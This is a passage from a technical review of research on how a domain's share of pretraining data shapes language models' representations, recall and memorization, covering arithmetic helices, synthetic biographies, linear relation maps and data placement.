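When arithmetic was scarce in the training data, the helix term raised average accuracy from 18% to 70%. These figures are averaged over training, so they reflect earlier learning as well as higher final accuracy. None of the eight seeds without the term reached 90% accuracy within 300 million tokens, but all of them did when training lasted four times as long.

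The most natural reading is that 0.6 million problems are enough to learn much of addition if the numbers are well arranged, but too few for the model to find a good arrangement in time. In a control that supports this reading, Hong and colleagues assigned the same helix points to the wrong numbers, and accuracy did not improve. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry, not from the extra loss itself.

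The helix term also gives the model the value of each number, which the text may lack. In another experiment, some three-digit numbers never appeared in an addition problem. Models without the term solved at most about 11% of problems involving those from 700 to 999, while models that kept it until the end solved 99%. When a number received another number's coordinates, models usually answered as if it were that other number. The jump from 18% to 70% therefore doesn't measure how much a model could gain by using the same text better.

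In the scarce setting, CKA similarity to the helix at the end of training was 0.62 without the extra term and 0.94 with it, although the term had been off for more than half the run. The paper gives these figures for only one seed. Two models with the same architecture and the same share of arithmetic in their training data can apparently end up with different representations of numbers, which weakens the case that the share alone determines the final representation.

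### Whether more arithmetic would produce the helix

The last two runs in the table allow a comparison that Hong and colleagues did not plan. Both runs contain about 2.3 million addition problems, and at any fraction of training they had trained on the same number. Addition made up 7% of the training data in one run and 2% in the other. Without the helix term, their average accuracies were 66.1% and 68.7%, respectively. The strict delay hypothesis predicts this similarity in performance. The comparison is imperfect because the longer run also had four times as much web text and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each setting.

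The extra problems may not have produced a helix. The published CKA comparison covers only the setting with the least arithmetic, so the models with more arithmetic may have learned to add with some other arrangement of numbers. A model can do well without closely matching the helix. In related runs, a simple code for tens and units had a CKA of only about 0.62 with the helix, yet using it as the target gave most of the same benefit. Splitting numbers into separate digit tokens helped about as much as the best version of the extra term, without any more arithmetic problems. The model may have lacked a way to tell that 47 is four tens and seven units, and a helix is only one way to provide that.

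In another of their experiments, a model caught up in accuracy after longer training without developing the same geometry. The models had to combine physical dimensions, such as length divided by time, written as made-up words. On the hardest held-out questions, a model without any extra terms needed four times as much training to match the accuracy of one that had them. Its CKA with the target geometry was then 0.53, against 0.97 for the other model. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and they used only two seeds for the longer runs.

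In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that more arithmetic would be enough. They trained models from scratch on addition alone. When the answers were several tokens long, the models developed circular representations of numbers. When each answer was a single token, the result varied with the optimizer. Hong and colleagues' problems include both kinds of answer, because sums below 1,000 are single tokens and larger sums take several, so it is hard to say which result applies.

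Ordinary text can also produce much of this geometry. Fu and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, and a linear probe on its token embeddings could identify a number's last digit far more accurately than chance. They then trained another model on the same text, but replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to how often each number occurs. This kept each number's frequency the same on average but removed any connection between the numbers and the surrounding words or one another. The probe's accuracy fell to chance.

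## The share below which biographies are not memorized

A model can't infer a person's birthday from other people's biographies, so it has to memorize arbitrary facts like this individually. This makes biographies a good test of the delay hypothesis. If only exposure matters, a model trained on a smaller share of biographies should recall just as many of them once it has trained for long enough. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that such a model may still recall almost none. They measured recall, not activations, so their results show what a model can reproduce but give much less evidence about how it represents people or biographies.

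### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with five attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into web text. They trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested how many of the attributes each model could recall. The table gives average recall for the 70-million-parameter model over three seeds.

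| Share of biographies | 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8% | 7.3% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Recall was near zero at every share up to 25% and improved steadily above 30%. The 410-million-parameter model's recall rose more suddenly, from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed share, models below a critical size memorized very few biographies, while larger models memorized most.

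Gu and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The smaller model's change looks more like a sharp bend than a jump, since recall is still climbing when the biographies' share is 15 percentage points above where recall starts to rise. The larger model's change looks like a jump, but Gu and colleagues did not repeat those runs with other seeds.

### Where the data depart from pure delay

Suppose a model needs a fixed number of exposures to each biography, whatever the share. The number of training steps T needed at share r is then

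T = constant / r

so halving the share doubles the steps. Gu and colleagues found that the steps needed to reach a given recall did grow linearly with 1/r, but only for shares above 40%. At lower shares they grew much faster. A power law fitted to the required steps has an exponent of about 3.84, which means that halving the share multiplies the steps by 14 and the exposures by 7.

They also trained two models for much longer at a share of 20%. The table compares these with the runs at 40%. The exposures at 40% are calculated from those at 20%, assuming the standard run is 32 billion tokens.

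| Model | Share | Total tokens | Exposures per biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 40% | 32 billion | about 375 | 40% |
| 70 million | 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 410 million | 40% | 32 billion | about 100 | 80% |
| 410 million | 20% | 128 billion | about 200 | near zero |

The smaller model trained at a 20% share saw each biography eight times as often as the one trained at 40%, but still recalled almost nothing. Even the steep power law overestimates recall here, predicting about 40% after 14 × 32 ≈ 460 billion tokens.

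This is strong evidence against the strict delay hypothesis, at least for recall. The looser form is harder to rule out, because the model might learn the biographies eventually. But 512 billion tokens is already about 7,300 for every parameter, so a delay that long would hardly matter in practice. (Expressed as a compute slowdown, like the effect of filtering out medical text, it would be at least 16-fold for a mere halving of the share.)

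The two 70-million-parameter runs also differ in their amount of web text. The run with a 40% share of biographies has 19 billion tokens of web text, while the long run, with a 20% share, has 410 billion. Longer training gave the model more chances to learn the biographies, but also far more web text to learn instead.

### How a model might allocate its capacity

The smaller model could easily have stored the biographies if it had trained on nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on synthetic biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. One of their biographies contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The exposure figures above imply that Gu and colleagues' smaller model had about 34 million tokens of distinct biographies to learn. At 100 tokens each,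 that is roughly a third of a million people and 16 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 140 million bits.

However, the model has to predict web text with the same parameters, and web text contains far more than a model this small can store. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited room and takes whatever is worth the most for the space it occupies. In simplified form, their argument runs as follows. Let M be the model's capacity and m the part it uses for biographies. Its total loss is

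L = r × L_bio(m) + (1 − r) × L_web(M − m)

The biographies are unrelated and equally frequent, so each unit of capacity spent on them lowers the biography loss by the same amount, v, until the model has stored them all. Web text gives diminishing returns, because some of its patterns are much more useful than others. Its loss follows a power law in the capacity x that the model spends on it:

L_web(x) = C + A x^(−α)

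Differentiating this gives the value of the last unit spent on web text, αA x^(−(α+1)). If the model spends everything on web text, moving one unit to biographies lowers the total loss only if

r v > (1 − r) αA M^(−(α+1))

The critical share r* is the share at which the two sides are equal:

r* / (1 − r*) = (αA/v) M^(−(α+1))

When r* is small, the left side is close to r*, so the critical share falls as a power of model size, with exponent α + 1. If biographies make up less than the critical share of the training data, storing them would raise the model's total loss, so the model does not memorize them. Elhage and colleagues' small network dropped a rare feature for much the same reason. The condition does not include the number of training steps, so more training on the same mixture does not lead the model to memorize the biographies.

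The change can be sharp. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 100 units of capacity. The last unit spent on web text lowers web loss by 0.001, and a unit spent on biographies lowers biography loss by 0.003.

| Share of biographies | Value of a unit spent on biographies | Value of the last unit spent on web text | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0006 | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | Web text |
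| 25% | 0.25 × 0.003 = 0.00075 | 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 | Equal |
| 40% | 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 | 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 | Biographies |

Suppose that all the biographies together need 10 units. As the model moves capacity away from web text, each unit left for web text becomes more valuable. With α = 0.283, the last of 90 units is worth 0.00114, compared with 0.001 for the last of 100, so storing every biography is worthwhile once their share reaches 27.6%. The best model therefore goes from storing none of them to storing all of them as their share rises from 25% to 27.6%. Doubling the model's capacity lowers the critical share from 25% to 12%.

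The real 70-million-parameter model changed more gradually than this, even though the biographies would have needed a similar fraction of its capacity. The theory describes the best possible model of a given size, and training may not produce that model.

Gu and colleagues also tested the power law and measured an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted. The 410-million-parameter model needed a higher share than the 70-million-parameter one, although it was larger. This is probably mostly because it had nearly four times as much biography text to learn, so each person appeared less often at any given share and v was smaller.

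That does not seem to be the full explanation. With an exponent of 1.283, a model 5.9 times as large should need about a tenth of the share for the same biographies. Allowing for the extra people, the larger model's critical share should have been around 11% to 14%, but it was between 30% and 40%. The larger model may have been undertrained, since its long training run showed it each biography only 200 times. If so, its failure at 20% is still evidence against strict delay, because the 40% run did well with half the exposures. But the larger model might have learned the biographies with more training, and the claim that training longer does not help rests mainly on results from the smaller model.

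### Forgetting between exposures

A smaller share also means more training tokens between repetitions of the same fact. For the 70-million-parameter model, a given biography recurred about every 85 million tokens at a share of 40%, and about every 170 million at 20%. If the model forgets most of what it learned about a fact between repetitions, it may never retain enough to recall it.

A simple calculation shows that forgetting can also make longer training useless. Suppose each exposure strengthens a memory by g, and a fraction ρ of its strength survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the strength just after each one levels off at

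g / (1 − ρ)

After repeated exposures, the memory ends up ten times as strong as after a single one if ρ is 0.9, but only 1.1 times as strong if ρ is 0.1, however many exposures follow. We therefore can't tell from the failure of the 512-billion-token run whether the model lacked capacity for the biographies or kept forgetting them.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. In their simplest setting, they trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is task frequency multiplied by feature strength. This is close to the marginal-value rule above. Narrow networks failed on rare tasks, and training them up to ten times longer did not reduce their loss.

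To isolate forgetting, researchers withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. The capacity argument alone would not predict this, because changing the spacing changes neither the task's share of the data nor the network's capacity.

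The same happened in language models. Huang and colleagues inserted an artificial task into ordinary pretraining text, with N examples every N batches and N between 1 and 100. Short gaps between insertions made almost no difference, but long ones led to a higher loss on the task. They also examined the neurons that the task depends on most. In a model with 20 million parameters, weight updates from other text often happened to point along the task's direction (average cosine similarity of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09). In a model with a billion parameters, the average was close to zero, so training on ordinary text disturbed the task much less.

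### More exposures per fact at the same share

In both explanations, memorization depends on how often each fact appears, which a developer can change without changing the share. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first is to discard some of the biographies at random, so that the rest recur more often. The second is to add short restatements of the facts, which take up fewer tokens than full biographies, so the facts can appear more often within the same share. Both improved recall, but the first works only if the developer discards enough biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept 62.5% of them, recall was still only about 1%.

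Independent evidence supports the idea that a model can know more after training on fewer facts. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) selected training text to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more even. A 110-million-parameter model trained on the selected part of Wikipedia memorized 1.3 times as many facts as one trained on all of it, matching a model more than ten times its size.

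How much a model memorizes also depends on the rest of the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li gave useful biographies one-eighth of the tokens and filled the remainder with biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing less than once on average. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as a model trained without the filler. This reduction disappeared when they instead filled the remaining seven-eighths with 1,000 biographies repeated many times. The reason may be that filler competes with the useful facts only while the model still has something to learn from it.

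With longer training in that experiment, the deficit shrank from 20-fold to 3-fold after 300 exposures and 1.3-fold after 1,000. This looks much more like a delay than the result at a 20% share does, even though the useful share here was only 12.5%. The reason may be that storing facts about people who will probably never reappear helps a model little, so the filler slows learning without offering a better use of the model's capacity. Patterns in web text do recur, so storing them is more useful.

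The recovery is always measured against a model that had only 100 exposures and no filler, which makes it look more complete than it is. That model stores about 1 bit per parameter, while 1,000 exposures without filler give about 2. At equal exposure, the model trained with filler therefore still stored less by a factor of roughly 2.6.

Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a web page might begin with its domain name. At 100 exposures, this reduced the deficit from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, the model matched the one trained without filler for 100 exposures. The share and the number of exposures were the same as before, so they are not enough to predict how much a model will memorize.

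### Repeated text in math, code and medicine

Making each fact more frequent usually means covering fewer facts or using fewer distinct documents, which could make the model worse on text it has not seen. In their August 2026 experiments on repeated text, Li and colleagues found that the size of this effect varies between domains. They measured validation loss, not recall or representations, and trained every model on more than 100 tokens per parameter.

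The table gives their results for four domains. For the last column, they took distinct text equal to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the run and trained on it up to seven times.

| Domain | Replacing distinct text with repeats at a fixed share | Best number of passes when the share can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Little effect up to four passes | 5 to 6 |
| Code | Loss rises noticeably | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | Loss rises sharply beyond two passes | 3 to 4 |
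| Medicine | Loss rises noticeably | 3 to 4 |

At a fixed share, distinct text gave the lowest loss in every domain. A developer who has plenty of medical text and wants a model to predict unseen medical text would therefore do better to use more of it than to repeat a small part. The remedies for biographies are aimed at memorization instead, because a model can't predict unseen biographies from the ones in its training data.

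The optimal number of passes correlated at −0.94 with the lowest loss achieved in each setting, so domains that are easier to predict could be repeated more. Li and colleagues suggest that each pass teaches the model more about the domain but also fits it more closely to incidental details of the particular documents, and that the second effect outweighs the first sooner in noisy text. The amount of distinct text hardly affected the optimum (correlation 0.02), but decaying the learning rate early made loss rise after fewer passes.

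When the share was fixed, repeating documents barely changed the loss on scientific papers and news, which were outside the repeated domain. So the number of distinct documents seems to matter mostly within that domain.

### From arbitrary facts to biology

A threshold at 25% or 30% probably doesn't apply directly to biology, for two reasons. It would be alarming if it did, because biology might make up 1% of a corpus.

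The first is model size. If the power law held from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the critical share for the smaller model's set of biographies would fall to between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on whether the predicted or the measured exponent is used. The result for the 410-million-parameter model suggests that such extrapolations can be much too low. Developers also expect a larger model to learn many more facts, which would raise the critical share.

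The second reason is that biology has shared structure. A model can't infer one person's employer from another's, but once it has learned what enzymes do, it can better predict text about thousands of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general regularity helps with one biology token in 1,000 and an isolated fact helps with one in 10 million. If both take up the same capacity and help equally when they apply, the regularity helps 10,000 times as much overall, so its critical share is correspondingly lower. At 1% biology, a large model could have learned nearly all the common regularities but not many rare facts, such as the binding partners of an obscure protein.

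Raising biology to 4% would bring another group of facts above their thresholds. Because facts in real text vary so much in frequency, average performance would improve gradually even if each fact had a sharp threshold.

Results from more natural settings are gradual or noisy. When Gaber and colleagues inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Such questions can reward partial knowledge that a test of exact recall would miss. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 training steps. The model learned 8% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together in only 1 to 10 passages during an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000. One would expect neither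 result if a single frequency separated the facts a model knows from those it doesn't. But the passage count is only a proxy for exposure, since a passage can mention both the subject and the answer without stating the fact.

Shared structure doesn't remove thresholds altogether. Gu and colleagues also found abrupt transitions with simple calculations, such as the slope of a line through two points. Huang and colleagues used two tasks with rules that a model could apply to new examples: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their models had 4 million to 4 billion parameters and trained on up to 210 billion tokens. Only the larger ones learned the tasks when examples were rare.

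Huang and colleagues also looked inside the models, providing some of the more direct evidence on representation. For the comparison task, a trained model places the tokens in order along a single direction in its first layer. They tested how well a linear regression could recover this order from other models' activations. In models with a billion parameters, the order was clearer and appeared sooner when the task was more frequent. A rare task can therefore be missing from the representation as well as from the answers. However, the delay hypothesis also predicts that the order would appear sooner for a more frequent task, and these runs do not establish whether the low-frequency models would have caught up.

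Their tasks had their own structure but shared little with the surrounding text, because the tokens were chosen at random. Biology overlaps with chemistry, medicine and ordinary English, which can all help a model learn it. In this respect the tasks are probably more like the biographies than like biology, so they may overstate how much a model would fail to learn about biology if it made up a small share of the data.

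A model that recalls none of the biographies could still represent them well as a kind of text. It could recognize a biography, predict a date after "was born on" and assign sensible probabilities to the months, without connecting any name to a birthday. The model trained at 20% might then have much the same general representation of biographies as the one trained at 40%, and lack only the information tied to each name. A researcher could test this by comparing the two models' activations at the names and, separately, at the words just after them, using biographies of new people and of people in both models' training data. If the activations differed by more than the seed baseline only for people in the training data, the lower share would have kept the model from learning particular facts but left its representation of the domain largely intact.

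## How often a fact appears and when its linear representation forms

Researchers chose how often each fact appeared in the biography experiments, but in ordinary text some facts appear millions of times and others only a handful. At every checkpoint of a single training run, the model has therefore been trained on some facts far more often than others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) uses this variation to study whether the representation of a relation depends on exposure or on how far training has progressed. Unlike most research on the frequency of facts, it examines activations.

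### A relation as a linear map

A relation links subjects to objects. In the relation "plays the instrument", Miles Davis is a subject and "trumpet" is the matching object. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers hold a vector s at the last token of the name. The later layers use s to compute a final vector o, from which the readout predicts "trumpet". This computation, o = F(s), is nonlinear. But Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations one linear map approximates it for most subjects:

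F(s) ≈ βWs + b

The researchers derive the map from the model's own computation, so they don't need to train a probe. For each of eight example subjects, they compute the Jacobian J of F, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of J over the examples, and b is the average of F(s) − Js. This map underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another, so they multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

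Two scores describe how good the map is:

- **Faithfulness** is the fraction of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token.
- **Causality** is the fraction of successful edits. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, the researchers take o from Miles Davis and o′ from the guitarist Cat Stevens, then add Δs = W†(o′ − o) to s. Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that ignores its weakest directions. The edit succeeds if the model now predicts "guitar".

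In GPT-J, faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. But a model can state facts correctly without representing the relation linearly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, although no linear method reached more than 6% faithfulness for the relation between companies and their CEOs.

The linear form may affect what a model can learn next. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Europe. They taught a model that Paris goes with "crab" and tested whether it would also match Munich with "crab". In each of 11 models, success across 70 relations correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how accurately a linear probe read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled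 for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appear in pretraining text. Two models with equal recall could therefore differ in how well they extend what they know.

### Counting facts up to each checkpoint

OLMo's training batches can be reconstructed from its released data, so Merullo and colleagues could count how many training sequences before a given checkpoint contained both the subject and the object of a fact. They averaged these counts over the facts in each of 25 factual relations and compared the averages with the quality of the linear map at eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J they had counts only for the whole corpus, so they could not study timing in that model.

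The co-occurrence of a fact's subject and object is only a proxy for exposure to the fact, but in the OLMo models it had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. How often the two appear together seems to matter more than how often either appears.

The table gives the average number of co-occurrences above which mean causality exceeded 0.9. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B.)

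| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The co-occurrence threshold for the smaller OLMo model was more than twice that for the larger one. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size, especially since GPT-J was trained on a different corpus. Linear maps become reliable at the threshold, but some relations had good ones below it.

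The threshold applies to the average across a relation's facts, not to each fact. If one fact in a relation co-occurs 10,000 times and nine others 100 times each, the average is 1,090, but nine of the ten facts are well below that. A linear map that fits a relation well can also produce answers about subjects that don't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects from 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

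### Linear maps at any stage of training

A relation's linear representation could form at any stage of pretraining once its facts were frequent enough on average. Relations with very frequent facts already had good linear representations at 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way to the last checkpoint tested. Other relations developed them much later, when their facts had appeared a similar number of times.

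Suppose that OLMo-7B's threshold of about 2,000 co-occurrences is exact. A relation whose facts co-occur 50 times per billion tokens would reach it after 40 billion tokens, and one whose facts co-occur once per billion would need 2 trillion. Making the second relation's facts four times as common would reduce that to 500 billion tokens, as the strict delay hypothesis predicts.

The threshold might be different at another corpus share, but this cannot be tested with a single run. In the biography experiments, when a low share was halved, the model needed about seven times as many exposures to recall a fact.

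In a toy experiment, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained small transformers on mostly true statements, varied the share of false ones, and tested whether a linear direction in the models' representations separated the two. The direction took longer to appear when false statements were rarer, but it still appeared when they made up 0.1% of the data. This supports the looser form of the delay hypothesis, at least for whether a direction exists.

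### Other differences between frequent and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot claim that frequency causes linear representations to form. For any one relation, the number of times its facts have appeared can only rise during training, so exposure and training stage always increase together. Separating the two requires comparing different relations, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers, which differ in much more than frequency.

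Facts also differ in how explicitly text states them. In *LMEnt*, the billion-parameter model was more likely to know a very frequent fact if passages named both the subject and the answer, instead of using pronouns or descriptions such as "the 47th president". Explicit statements may therefore help a model learn a fact more than the same number of indirect references.

The number of possible answers also varies between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that a map can look faithful because there are few possible answers. Landmarks, for example, can be on only a handful of continents. Scoring only the first token can have a similar effect. When asked where people had studied, OLMo 3 7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match those answers without identifying any university.

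They also found a weaker link with frequency. Across 28 relations in the finished OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.46 with co-occurrence, depending on how they averaged the counts, and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. The best predictor they describe for this model was how readily it produced the answer after a neutral phrase, "[subject] is known for", which contains no information about the relation. This predictor's correlation with faithfulness was as high as 0.77. This might mean that linear maps work when the answer is one of the first things the model associates with the subject. Frequent co-occurrence could well produce such associations, so the two explanations are compatible.

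These correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.82 from the earlier study. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents instead of training sequences. They also tested only the finished model, not the early checkpoints, when many relations had appeared only a few times in training.

One result from the same paper avoids the problem of comparing different relations. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a map from countries to capitals and tested it on 22 countries whose capitals the model knew. It gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the standard dataset, but for only 5 of 13 added countries that appear less often in text. The samples are small and the countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that frequency matters within a relation too.

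A researcher could test the effect of frequency directly by inventing several relations with the same numbers of subjects, possible answers and sentence templates, inserting them into pretraining text at different rates, and fitting linear maps at each checkpoint. If linear representations formed after the same number of exposures at every rate, that would be strong evidence that the number of exposures determines when they form.

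### Estimating frequency from a finished model

If frequency affects linear representations, the quality of those representations should help predict how often terms appeared in pretraining. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted term frequency from inputs that included the faithfulness and causality of the linear maps. They trained the forest on measurements from one language model and tested it on the other, using relations left out of the forest's training.

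For GPT-J, 65% of the predictions of object frequency made with the linear-map measurements were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when using only the language model's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31% when always guessing the average frequency. The linear-map measurements helped less in predicting how often a subject and object appeared together. For OLMo, 68% of those predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with 67% from guessing the average.

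Individual errors could be very large. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, which is too low by a factor of about 200, even though the object and relation are the same. The method might give a rough idea of what a developer trained on, but it is far too imprecise to tell whether biology made up 1% or 4% of a corpus, since even a prediction counted as correct can be off by more than a factor of four.

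The test shows that differences in exposure can measurably affect a finished model. This result does not distinguish between the two main hypotheses, because the representations of rare terms might have improved with further training.

### Recall by model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested many more models and topics, but only for recall. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automatic service checked the details of each reference against databases, and a language model judged its relevance. The quality score is the product of the two ratings and runs from 0 to 1.

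The developers of most of these models have not released their training data, so Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public database, as a proxy for its frequency. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

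For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the expression in brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. With 40,000 works, quality rises to 0.42. By this formula, the model would need about 54% more parameters to improve as much without the extra works. Quadrupling a topic's frequency therefore improves recall moderately, with no sharp threshold, although individual facts could still have thresholds.

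Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and the full formula, which adds topic frequency, explains 60%. The fit treats all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, so the published standard errors understate the uncertainty. A topic with more works also has more distinct facts to learn, so S mixes the number of facts with how often each one appears.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. In *LMEnt*, by contrast, larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but improved little on rarer ones. Those models had at most a billion parameters, so even the largest may have been too small to retain the rare facts.

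Tests of finished models cannot show whether a model just takes longer to learn rare topics. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured recall at six OLMo checkpoints. The link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appeared early and grew stronger, so rare facts showed no sign of catching up over that period. They might still catch up later, once the model has learned most of the frequent ones.

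### Interference as an explanation

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with superposition, treating the interference between overlapping facts as noise. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so they take this as the noise level. They assume that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency f, and that the model recalls the fact when

f^k > 1/√N

where k is an unknown constant. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, while a more frequent fact has a stronger signal. To get from this condition to the formula, they also assume that N grows as a power of the number of parameters, that the frequencies of facts follow a power law, and that a logistic curve converts the fraction of facts above the noise into a quality score.

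They measured only recall, not signal strength or the overlap between directions. From their data, they can estimate the combined effect of these assumptions but cannot test each one separately. They describe the formula as consistent with superposition, not derived from it. Other explanations also predict better recall for larger models and more frequent facts. One is that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces its loss most.

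OLMo would be a good model for testing the interference account, because researchers can count how often facts appear in its training data and examine its activations. They could estimate a direction for each fact in a large set and check whether frequent facts have stronger signals and less interference, as the account predicts. The existing linear maps do not settle this, because their scores, like probe accuracy, do not measure overlap.

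## Giving the same domain text early or late

A corpus share is an average over a whole training run. A developer with four billion tokens of biology could spread them evenly over a run of 100 billion tokens or save them all for the last ten billion, and biology would make up 4% of the data either way. Under the strict delay hypothesis, the two finished models should represent biology alike because they trained on equal amounts of it. Several studies compare early with late placement, but most measure loss, and many also change the total amount of domain text.

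### Mixing in a small dataset from the start

Developers who have only a little specialist text usually save it for fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested including it in pretraining as well. In that experiment, researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They compared it with models fine-tuned in the same way whose pretraining data had contained 0.1% to 5% domain text from the start. At 5%, pretraining made about 33 passes over the domain text, and some runs repeated it as many as 50 times.

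After fine-tuning, early exposure lowered the loss on unseen domain text by up to 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The models with early exposure had trained on far more domain text in total, but extra passes during fine-tuning would not have closed the gap. Fine-tuning already ran until the loss on unseen text stopped falling, and that loss began to rise after about five passes. When the same documents were mixed with general text, the model could train on them dozens of times with much less overfitting.

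Adding the domain text early was not always better. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding it at a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens worked better than any share the researchers tried from the start. One of those was 0.1% over 200 billion tokens. Both models were trained on 200 million tokens of music, or nearly seven passes, at the same average share, but they ended with different losses. The researchers suspect that early mixing produces different representations, but they did not examine activations.

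### Equal loss, unequal forgetting

Feng and colleagues tested whether when a model sees domain text in training affects how well it retains what it learns from that text. They trained models with 135 million parameters in three stages. They pretrained the models on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained them on a music dataset of up to 300 million tokens. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on chemistry, which made them forget some of the music. In some runs, they also mixed between a quarter and all of the music text into pretraining, where it made up at most about 3% of the tokens.

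When post-training continued until the music loss stopped falling, all the models reached nearly the same loss, regardless of how much music was in their pretraining data. After further training on chemistry, the models with more music in pretraining had lower music loss. Models with similar loss can therefore respond differently to the same further training. But here too, the models with early exposure had trained on more music in total.

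Another experiment removed that difference by having every model make one pass over the music text, part of it in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving more of the music into pretraining raised the music loss immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. This is good evidence that placement matters at a fixed exposure, at least for retention. The best split is less clear, because the paper puts it between the two extremes but also describes retention as improving consistently as more music moves into pretraining, which would make it best to put all the music there.

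Early exposure also helped most models with a billion parameters, except that it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instructions and learning the new task in a model post-trained on the instruction collection FLAN. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry. The model forgot less of the familiar post-training examples, meaning those that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the post-trained model predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

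These results all concern loss. They show that the models' weights differ in a way that affects later training, but two such models could still produce similar activations for the same piece of music.

### Learning in order of singular value

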